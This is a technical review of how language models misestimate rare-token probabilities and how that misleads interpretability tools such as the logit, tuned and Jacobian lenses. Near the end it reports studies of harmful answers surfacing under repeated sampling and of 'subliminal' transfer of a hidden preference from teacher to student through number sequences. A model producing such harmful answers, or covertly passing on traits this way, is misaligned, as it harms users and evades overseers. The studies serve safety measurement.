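Stories have no complete list of valid continuations, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues created labels. They forced Qwen3.5-35B to use a particular next token, let it finish the text with its most likely tokens, and asked a language model to grade the result. They counted a token as valid if the text scored at least 9 out of 10. After "In", the token "eeded" (rank 208) led to a story beginning "Ineeded to write", which scored 7, while "Darth" (rank 35,007) led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, which scored 10. As they moved the cutoff down to rank 80,000, the share of valid tokens dropped sharply near the top, but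 valid tokens kept appearing far down the list.

This is good evidence that rank is a poor guide to whether a token makes sense, but weaker evidence that the ranks are wrong as estimates of frequency. Missing spaces are common in web text and few stories begin with "In Darth", so a perfectly calibrated base model might also rank "eeded" above "Darth".

The labels are also uncertain. On 100 texts, the grader agreed with human labels about 81% of the time. If it wrongly accepted 5% of 80,000 bad tokens, 4,000 of them would be labeled valid, most with very low probabilities. The model may also make a strange token look valid by how it continues the text, as when it joined "In" and "edible" into "Inedible". Using ten sampled completions instead of the single most likely one hardly changed the results, but this doesn't address errors by the grader.

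### Entropy against log loss

If a model's distribution were exactly right, its entropy (the average $-\ln p$ on text it generates) would equal its loss on human text. To measure the difference between the two, Cao and colleagues gave base models the first 128 tokens of 5,000 human texts per dataset and limited each sample to 1,024 tokens.

The entropy of the generated text rose as the text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed about the same or fell slightly. The suggested cause is that one odd token led to more, as in the smoothed 5-gram model.

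Larger models had this problem almost as badly on ordinary text. The gap between entropy and loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap only about 11% smaller. On programming solutions the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the gap. Cao and colleagues connect this difference to the steeper power law of token frequencies in code, but they consider the connection tentative because they had only three datasets.

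The exponents also differed between model families. Llama 2 and Pythia had exponents near 0 on text and −0.2 on code, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had exponents of about −0.13 on text and −0.35 on code. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families used better training data, but most of the details are not public.

The other studies also found that size had modest effects. LeBrun and colleagues found that GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, mostly within the margin of error. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared nine model sizes and found that larger models separated valid from invalid tokens only slightly better on average. When they required 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, the share of valid continuations recovered stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. But that comparison used only three prompts and positions. Agreement with corpus counts generally improved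 with size, but those counts include many predictable strings that a larger model can learn.

Entropy is sensitive to the total probability in the tail. If 127,900 tokens have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each, they contribute about 0.21 nats to the entropy, compared with less than 0.003 nats at 10⁻⁹ each. But like Full-ECE, entropy doesn't change if "RandomRedditor" and "Petroleum" swap probabilities. Entropy also rises if the model splits probability too evenly among the plausible tokens, even when the tail stays the same.

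The build-up over many steps makes the evidence more indirect still. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, restate an earlier bound on the gap between entropy and loss for a text of *T* tokens:

$$|\text{loss} - \text{entropy}| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\bigl(T \ln V + \ln(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here both quantities are totals for the whole text, *V* is the vocabulary size, and ε is an upper limit on the model's average divergence per token from the true distribution. If ε is 1/*T*, the right side is larger than $T \ln V$, the highest entropy possible for a text of *T* tokens. For 1,000 tokens, an average error of 0.001 nats per token therefore makes the bound useless. A large entropy gap is compatible with very small errors at each step, and it doesn't show at which tokens the errors occurred.

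### A heavy tail with too little probability for rare text

Sampling studies suggest that the tail holds too much probability, while LeBrun and colleagues found that rare genuine sequences get too little. Both can be true because the tail contains plausible tokens, which get too little probability, as well as implausible ones, which get too much.

Suppose that in some context 1,000 unusual but sensible tokens have a true probability of 10⁻⁵ each, or 1% together, and 49,000 other tokens are impossible. The model gives each sensible token 5 × 10⁻⁶ and spreads the remaining 0.5% over the impossible ones, about 10⁻⁷ each. The group's total probability is still 1%, but each sensible token has half its true probability, and half of all draws from the group are nonsense. To get rid of the nonsense, a sampler would have to remove half of the group's probability, even though the model already underestimates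 the sensible tokens.

The mixture model of Hewitt and colleagues shows where one error turns into the other. If a token's true probability is $q_i$ and the smoothing distribution gives it $Q_i$, the ratio between the model's probability and the true one is

$$\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{Q_i}{q_i}$$

The model underestimates a token's probability if $q_i$ is larger than $Q_i$ and overestimates it if $q_i$ is smaller. If λ = 0.8 and the smoothing distribution is uniform over 50,000 tokens, the threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The model then gives a token with a true probability of 10⁻³ a probability of 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low. It gives a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ a probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is nearly five times too high, even if the token makes sense. The smoothing distribution is probably far from uniform, so the threshold would differ from token to token.

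In this model, the probability assigned to a token is always at least 0.8 times its true probability, so a single token can lose at most 0.22 nats. These factors multiply, so a sentence of twenty well-chosen tokens can lose up to 4.5 nats. A scrambled sentence gains probability at each nonsensical token, because almost all of that token's probability comes from the smoothing distribution. The model therefore reproduces the direction of both errors in the artificial language. It would explain why long sequences lost more than the sum of average token errors only if λ were also lower in the contexts that those sequences contain.

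The probability a model gives a tail token is therefore not enough to determine whether that probability is too high or too low, as in the earlier example of the broken forum pages.

### What post-training changes

The further training that turns a base model into a chat model has a different optimum from cross-entropy. In one common form, it maximises the expected reward while penalising divergence from the starting model, with a penalty weight β. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of an answer *y* and $r(y)$ its reward, the ideal result is

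$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 0.1, a difference of 1 in reward changes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers by a factor of about 22,000. The reward applies to whole answers, so the probability of a first token also depends on the rewards that answers starting with it tend to get. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but even so, the output no longer estimates how often a token follows the context in a corpus.

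The measured changes go in the expected direction. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, entropy was lower than loss, which is the opposite of the error in base models. The effect of size was not consistent across model families, however. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

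Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning can make post-trained language models follow a requested distribution. They fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts asking for a random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. Training on the correct probability of every possible next token worked about as well as training only on sampled numbers.

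On 12 types of distribution not used in training, the distance between the sampled numbers and the target typically fell by a factor of two to four. The divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the correct ones fell roughly tenfold. No temperature gave the original models the same combination of valid numbers and a good fit, so the training did more than flatten the output.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried 102 open requests, for instance for a city, an animal or a food. They counted how many first tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability, and how many of 100 answers were different. These are some of the results for the version trained on full distributions:

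| Model | First tokens covering 90%, before → after | Different answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 → 63 | 5.8% → 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 → 536 | 11% → 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 → 289 | 36% → 73% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45 → 711 | 57% → 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 → 86 | 36% → 19% |

The last two models spread their probability over more first tokens but gave fewer different answers, so a broader distribution is not always better. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied answers, but its score on a benchmark that rewards both novelty and quality fell from 3.8 to 2.2. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models under this version of the training. The clearest harm was to arithmetic reasoning, where scores fell substantially.

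The training targets in this version covered at most 1,001 possible numbers per prompt, and the loss still gave very unlikely tokens almost no weight. This training is a realistic way to make a model's main alternatives follow a stated distribution, but it doesn't restore corpus frequencies or teach the model whether "RandomRedditor" should rank above "Petroleum" after "My name".

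## How do these errors mislead interpretability tools?

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal states and weights to work out what it computes. Many of their tools score every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers then look at ranks, changes in log-probability or the top of a sorted list. These summaries can give a very unlikely token at least as much influence as a likely one.

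### Ranks and log-probabilities

Suppose an analyst switches off one part of the network, and the probability of "RandomRedditor" after "My name" rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. The token's log-probability rises by 4.6 nats, but it gains only 0.00001% of the total probability. On the bell curve used earlier for GPT-2's logits, with a standard deviation of 3, it moves from about rank 37,000 to rank 9,000. If "is" instead rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it gains 40% of the total probability, but its log-probability rises by only 0.6 nats and its rank may not change.

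Ranks are especially unstable in the middle of the vocabulary, where the logits are crowded. At the centre of this bell curve, there are about 6,700 tokens per nat, so an error of 0.1 nats moves a token by about 670 places. Rounding can also create ties. Many programs store numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has steps of 0.125 between 16 and 32. With logits of that size, more than 800 tokens could have exactly the same value, and their order would depend on how the sorting program breaks ties.

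### Divergences between distributions

To compare whole distributions, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence KL(*P*‖*Q*) weights each token's log-probability difference by the token's probability under *P*, so swapping *P* and *Q* changes the result. A plain average over the vocabulary gives every token the same weight.

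Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and two plausible tokens split nearly all the probability 60 to 40. Half of the remaining tokens have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each and the other half 10⁻⁹ each, so the tail holds about 0.25% of the probability. The table shows how four changes affect each measure, in nats.

| Change | D(before‖after) | D(after‖before) | Mean absolute log-probability difference |
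|---|---|---|---|
| One 10⁻⁷ token and one 10⁻⁹ token swap | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00018 |
| The two halves of the tail swap | 0.011 | 0.011 | 4.6 |
| Every tail token becomes 100 times less likely | 0.009 | 0.002 | 4.6 |
| The two plausible tokens go from 60/40 to 50/50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.000008 |

The plain average almost entirely measures the tail. Swapping a single pair barely changes the KL divergence, but swapping the whole tail raises it more than half as much as the visible change from 60/40 to 50/50. A small KL divergence between two models is therefore very little evidence about whether they agree on any one unlikely token, and some of it may come from thousands of tail tokens that nobody looked at.

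The direction of the KL divergence matters most when one distribution gives non-negligible probability to a token that the other almost rules out. If an intermediate layer gives 1% to a token that the final layer puts at 10⁻⁹, and the two distributions otherwise agree, D(final‖intermediate) is 0.010 nats and D(intermediate‖final) is 0.15 nats. The usual choice puts the final distribution first, so it barely penalises intermediate layers for giving probability to tokens that the final layer almost rules out.

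### Subtracting one tail from another

Another common method is to sort tokens by how much their log-probability differs between two models, prompts or layers. This can rank nonsensical tokens above sensible ones, as people who build text generators found early on. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores each token by its log-probability under a strong model minus its log-probability under a weak one, and gives the example of "NetMessage", which makes no sense in its context but gets a high score. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ under the strong model and 10⁻⁹ under the weak one scores 4.6, while a sensible token at 0.5 and 0.1 scores only 1.6.

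*PromptCD* (2026) describes the same problem for the difference between one model's predictions under two prompts, and *LoopCD* (2026) describes it for the difference between earlier and later passes through a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. All three methods are limited to tokens already plausible under the preferred distribution. Without that restriction, an analyst who lists the tokens that rose most after fine-tuning is sorting by the same unreliable score.

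Random noise alone can fill a list of the tokens whose probabilities rose by the largest factor between two models. Suppose the models differ only by independent random noise in each logit, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Among 50,000 tokens, the largest increase would average about 4.2 nats, or roughly a 70-fold rise in probability, and the top 20 would typically all have risen at least 28-fold. Real logits don't vary independently, because tokens with similar rows in the output matrix move together. The tokens at the top may therefore seem to share a theme, which can mislead the analyst further.

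### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state to get a distribution over the vocabulary for every layer. In GPT-2, the middle layers often gave plausible predictions, such as "million" after "model with 175", where the correct word was "billion". Some of the earliest layers gave what nostalgebraist called "weird nonsense", such as "Garland".

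A transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. The final hidden state is therefore the state at layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add:

$$\mathbf{h}_L = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(\mathbf{h}_k)$$

The logit lens decodes a hidden state as if the later layers added nothing to it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) points out that what these layers add may be far from zero on average, and that the output layer comes to rely on it. The paper also reports that the statistical structure of hidden states drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation from there on. The output matrix was fitted only to final hidden states, so it was never trained to give sensible logits for these earlier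 ones.

The normalisation step rescales every hidden state to a standard size, so an early state with hardly any information about the next token can still produce widely spread logits and a high probability for the top token.

Belrose and colleagues measured the bias by averaging the lens's distribution over many positions and comparing it with the average final distribution. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. When tokens are weighted by their average final-layer probability, a bias of 4 to 5 bits means that the lens gives a typical token between 1/16 and 1/32 of that probability.

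The logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo and better on GPT-2. The measure also gives more weight to tokens that the final layer often predicts, so the 4 to 5 bits mostly describe common tokens that get too little probability. We can't tell from this figure which tail tokens get too much. Never-trained tokens are likely candidates, since unusual hidden states can raise their logits sharply.

The KL plots in *interpreting GPT* depend heavily on tail probabilities. They show divergences of well over 30 nats between the final distribution and the one from the input embeddings, followed by a sharp drop after the first layer. Nostalgebraist first took this as a sign that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. But if the final layer is nearly certain of one token, a divergence of 30 nats just means that the logit lens gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹³ at the input. We learn little from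 the difference between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰, since in both cases the input embedding did not predict the token. After readers objected that KL divergence is not symmetric, nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead and found a much smaller jump.

In the same post, nostalgebraist also found that input tokens often stayed at ranks in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, in later layers, and suggested that the model may keep rare tokens available for copying. A simpler explanation is possible because GPT-2 has tied embeddings. An input token's embedding is part of the hidden state from the start and raises that token's logit until later layers cancel it, so the token's rank could stay fairly high even if no later layer used the information. Nostalgebraist was also cautious, noting that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved and calling the sense of scale "a wild guess".

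### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(\mathbf{h}) = \text{LogitLens}(\mathbf{A}_\ell \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

The vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ converts the layer's representation into the form the output layer takes as input. Training minimises the KL divergence from the final distribution to the lens's distribution. The trained lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested.

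The tuned lens is less certain to help with tail tokens. Its training loss weights each token by the probability the model finally gives it, so the loss constrains the order of tail tokens as weakly as ordinary training does. Even a perfect tuned lens would reproduce the errors in the model's own tail probabilities.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They removed directions from the hidden state one at a time. In one layer of Pythia 410M, each direction's effect on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens uses features that matter to the model's output, but they measured both effects by KL divergence, which mostly reflects likely tokens. When they compared the direction of changes in log-probability, they weighted each token by its final probability. Without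 these weights, rare tokens would have dominated the comparison, as they do in the last column of the table above.

### Training a lens on only the likely tokens

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, tested what happens when the training loss leaves the tail out completely. Computing a score for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so one of their methods uses only the 256 tokens that the model's final layer considers most likely. It rescales both distributions to sum to 1 over those tokens and matches them there. On GPT-2 Small this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes. They then measured the KL divergence from the final distribution over the full vocabulary:

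| Tokens in the training loss | Final layer | Mean of 12 layers | Layers 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| Top 256 | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| Top 1,024 | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled from the tail | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |

Restricting the lens's training loss to the top 256 tokens, which leaves out more than 99% of the vocabulary, barely changed the divergence at the final layer but raised the average across all layers by three quarters. The restricted loss stays the same if every logit outside the top 256 rises by 10, so it doesn't prevent the lens from giving those tokens far too much probability. The last layer's hidden state is already close to the output matrix's usual input, which probably keeps the tail low without any training. Early layers need a much larger correction, and the loss doesn't measure its effect on the tail. Adding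 a random sample of tail tokens to the loss removed most of the extra divergence in early layers.

Even lenses that fit equally well can rank tokens very differently. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared a standard tuned lens with a differently parameterised lens of the same size. Their average divergences were almost identical, at 0.543 and 0.539. But the two lenses agreed on the top token only 79% of the time, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) among their top 100 tokens was 0.57, meaning they ordered roughly one pair in five differently. In layers 0 to 3, a lens trained on the top 512 tokens had a slightly negative correlation with the standard one, at −0.08. If equally good lenses disagree this much about the top 100, a token's position around rank 9,000 in an intermediate layer may depend mainly on how the lens was trained.

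### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced another alternative in July 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It asks how a small change to the hidden state at some layer would change the final hidden state. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. As *Silent Dissent* (2026) sets out, the method averages it over many positions in ordinary text and applies the result before the usual output step:

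$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{logits} = \mathbf{W}\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Its aim differs from the tuned lens's. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country where some person was born. The model may work out the country without writing it. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that a tuned lens tends to show the capital instead of the country, because its training rewards any correlation with the final answer. The J-lens is meant to show the country, because it follows the average causal effect of the hidden state on the output.

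This is a reasonable argument for preferring the J-lens when looking for intermediate concepts. But the J-lens still uses the same output matrix, so it has the same problems with that matrix's rows. The averaging also relies on a small change having a similar effect in most contexts, which is least certain for unusual ones.

The scoring method can also introduce bias. *Silent Dissent* scores a named entity by the best rank in the whole vocabulary among the first tokens of its content words, which favors names with more content words. If ranks were random in a vocabulary of 150,000, the median score would be 75,000 for a name with one content word and about 31,000 for a name with three. Comparing the same name across conditions avoids this bias.

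In September 2026, an informal replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. The main measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top prediction, over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and practically tied at the remaining layer. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result.

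The replication's check against token frequency may be its most useful part. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the hidden state, and these amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still had the better rank, but its original 43 had come largely from a built-in preference for common tokens. In another variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the J-lens's entries, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But this version produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas.

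These results are weak evidence against the J-lens as a method. Gurnee and colleagues used about 1,000 sequences, the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, and recovering the final prediction is a poor test of a tool for finding intermediate concepts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a small advantage for the J-lens on Minerva-7B. The J-lens detected more prompts with suppressed tokens than the logit lens did in every range of layers, for example 25 against 21 in the later-middle layers. The extra detections help only if false alarms don't also increase.

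### Token lists for directions, neurons and features

Researchers often interpret a direction in the hidden state by listing the tokens it promotes. The direction may be the output of a neuron, a learned feature or the difference between two average hidden states. For a direction **v**, token *i* gets the score

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v} = \lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

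A long row therefore gets a more extreme score than a short row at the same angle. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 have rows 50% longer than the rest. For a random direction, these tokens fill on average about half of the top 20, though they are only 2% of the vocabulary. If their rows are twice as long, they fill 19 of the places. In the models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk that used standard Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer rows, so the top 20 in such a model could fill up with rare tokens whatever the direction does.

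Dividing each score by the row's length removes this effect but lets the average row affect the ranking. The average row adds the same amount to every token's dot product, but after the division that amount is larger for tokens with shorter rows. Suppose the shared amount is 1, and the direction adds another 0.5 for a relevant token and nothing for an irrelevant one. The dot products are 1.5 and 1.0. If the relevant token's row has length 2 and the irrelevant token's row has length 1, the divided scores are 0.75 and 1.0, so the irrelevant token ranks higher.

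Under-trained tokens can enter such lists as a group, because a direction that points even partly the same way as their rows raises all of them. A direction with a component along GPT-2's token-frequency direction will tend to sort the list by how common the tokens are. The list can also fail entirely to show what a neuron does, as with entropy neurons, which act mainly through the final normalisation.

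A direction's top tokens can share a theme even if the model never uses that direction, so a shared theme is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a random direction gives one token a score 3.5 standard deviations above average. A related token whose unembedding row has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first token's row has about an 18% chance of also making the top 20, compared with 0.04% for an unrelated token.

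Pettyjohn and colleagues counted toxic tokens in the lens output for six types of component in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried to reduce toxicity by modifying each type. The outputs of the feed-forward layers had the fewest toxic tokens, but modifying them reduced toxicity the most. Across the six types, the rank correlation between the number of toxic tokens and the reduction in toxicity was −0.43. With so few types, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the components with the most suggestive token lists matter most.

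### Reading the output matrix directly

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, the May 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its clusters of concerning vocabulary, applies this kind of list to the output matrix itself. It uses singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as

$$\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^\top$$

The columns of **V** are perpendicular directions in the hidden state, and the singular values in **S** measure how much the matrix scales each one. Each column of **U** gives every token a score for one direction. The paper lists the top 20 tokens for the 30 directions with the largest singular values in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

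The paper argues that normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state, so only its direction determines which tokens the model favours. The strongest directions of **W** would then be the main axes of word choice, and the tokens at their ends would reflect the training data. In Gemma, the tokens at the end of one such direction are mostly old English spellings such as "itſelf", with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. The paper concludes that Gemma's training data included a substantial volume of digitised historical documents. It also attributes Qwen's concerning clusters to that model's training data.

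The paper's one informative comparison was between base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen. Gemma's lists did not change. Some of Qwen's changed from brackets to words in several languages, but the concerning clusters appeared in both versions. This is good evidence that post-training did not create the clusters, but it doesn't show that they came from the training text, because both versions also have the same tokenizer vocabulary. The paper notes that small post-training updates should leave the strongest directions of a large matrix nearly unchanged, so we would expect the clusters to persist whatever their cause.

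The paper also measured each list's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the rows of its tokens. Cosine similarity ignores row length, but row length still affects which tokens are listed, because a token's score in **U** is $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}$ divided by the singular value. The paper did not subtract the average row, check the lists against token frequency, try random directions or run the models on any text.

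The average row could explain part of the coherence. If it is 40–45% as long as a typical row, as in the models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, two unrelated tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16 to 0.20. The 30 lists for GPT-OSS-120B have an average coherence of 0.14. That model's average row may well be shorter, but without knowing how similar its unrelated tokens are, we can't tell how much of the 0.14 reflects related tokens. A long average row would also tend to make the first singular value much larger than the rest, and Qwen's first is nearly six times its second.

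Gemma's long-s list scores 0.88, which is too high to explain this way unless the average row is very long. But high similarity can result from either extensive training or too little, because under-trained rows resemble each other. The old spellings might be common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. Other lists for Gemma contain fragments such as "nahilalakip" and "oredCriteria", which look more like tokenizer leftovers than a major part of a training corpus. Comparing these tokens with tokens known to be untrained would help decide between the two explanations.

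The sign of a singular direction is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a column of **U** and the matching column of **V** gives an equally valid decomposition. The paper's code lists only the tokens with the most positive scores, so it shows one end of each direction, and which end depends on the software. A large average row can give nearly all tokens scores of the same sign. If that sign comes out negative, the code lists the tokens that respond most weakly to the direction.

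The paper also proposes a score for finding under-trained tokens. It multiplies each of a token's entries in **U** by the matching singular value and adds up the absolute values of the results. These products are the coordinates of the token's row along the columns of **V**, so the score is another measure of row length. It picked out a well-known faulty token in GPT-OSS-120B, a Chinese phrase, and reserved entries that decode to empty text. But it will miss under-trained tokens with long rows, and its cutoff of two standard deviations below average would flag about 2% of any vocabulary whose scores follow a bell curve. The paper calls this cutoff a heuristic and says it needs testing against labelled tokens.

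The decomposition takes little compute and seems useful for finding vocabulary entries worth a closer look. The claim that it reveals what a model is "most likely to say" is much less well supported, because that also depends on which hidden states occur in practice. A direction can have a large singular value and a striking token list even if real text rarely moves the hidden state along it.

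## When does an unlikely token carry real information?

The best argument against ignoring the tail is that a probability tells us about the model even when it doesn't match how often the token appears in text. A model's probabilities determine what it generates, and another model trained on that output can pick up patterns from them.

### Miscalibrated or uninformative

Suppose a model gives "RandomRedditor" a probability of 10⁻⁷ at every position, although the token should never occur. Sampling a trillion tokens from this model without a cutoff would produce about 100,000 copies of it on average. If "My name" precedes one position in a million, a trillion tokens contain a million such positions, and the expected number of copies there is only 0.1.

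A miscalibrated probability can also be informative about text. If a model overestimated every tail token by a factor of 100, the order of those tokens and the ratios between them would still be right. Conversely, the unigram predictor is perfectly calibrated but ignores the context. So a calibration error alone is not a reason to dismiss the gap between "RandomRedditor" and "Petroleum". However, most of the errors described so far vary from token to token, so they distort the ratios too.

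### What research on rare outputs estimates

Small probabilities can come from rare inputs or from rare draws on one input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* is about rare inputs. It estimates how often a token *t* has the highest logit on inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[z_t(x) > z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\right]$$

In the paper's setup, the model always outputs its top token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. Suppose "RandomRedditor" has a probability of 10⁻⁷ on every input, while "Petroleum" has a probability of 0.9 on one input in ten million and almost zero on all others. If we sample from the full distribution, each token appears about once in ten million predictions. If we always take the top token, only "Petroleum" appears, so only "Petroleum" has a nonzero probability in the paper's sense.

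The paper compares methods that may run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these events by chance. The best methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs that make the token likely more often than *D* would, then weight each result to correct for this. Another method splits the final hidden states into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial hidden states. A baseline method fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest one. It did barely better than giving every token the same estimate, so in these small models the average and spread of a token's logit gap predicted poorly how often it ranked first.

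Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a chat model gives a harmful answer to a fixed input. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training. The table compares the answer produced by always choosing the most likely token with 10,000 sampled answers per request.

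| Model | Requests with a harmful top-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A classifier judged the answers, so some of those it flagged as harmful may be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, it did so for only 17.9%, which suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 on that model's answers, if false alarms are spread evenly over the requests. The rate could be higher for other models.

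These probabilities matter in practice even without a corpus to compare them with. Angell and colleagues point out that a harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would occur about once a day on average in a service with a million queries a day. They sampled from a less safe version of each model and reweighted the answers, matching the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

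These are probabilities of whole answers, each summed over a huge number of possible texts, and most are much larger than 10⁻⁷. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would appear in only about one in a thousand batches of 10,000 samples.

### Subliminal learning and token entanglement

Small changes in probability can also affect other models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student also came to prefer owls, though the data never mentioned them. They found this effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

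*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes token entanglement as an explanation. Because of the softmax bottleneck, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". The teacher then writes "087" more often. The student learns to give "087" a higher probability, which raises the probability of "owl".

In terms of the output matrix, moving the hidden state a small distance ε along the row for "owl" changes the logit of "087" by

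$$\Delta z_{087} = \varepsilon\, \mathbf{w}_{087} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{owl}}$$

The dot product is symmetric, so a step along the row for "087" raises the logit of "owl" by as much as an equal step along the row for "owl" raises that of "087". If the rows have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.1, a step along the row for "owl" that raises its logit by 10 raises that of "087" by 1. This makes "087" about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose row is at right angles to that of "owl".

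Zur and colleagues found that a number in the prompt can change which animal a model names as its favourite, even without fine-tuning. When they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals.

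Preventing the teacher from choosing tokens with a probability below 5% reduced the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%. Less likely tokens therefore contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. Tokens below this cutoff can still appear many times in the training data, which contained about 30,000 sampled numbers. If a number's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its expected count rises from 30 to 60, which is easy to detect. If it rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the expected count rises from 0.003 to 0.3, and the student will most likely never see it.

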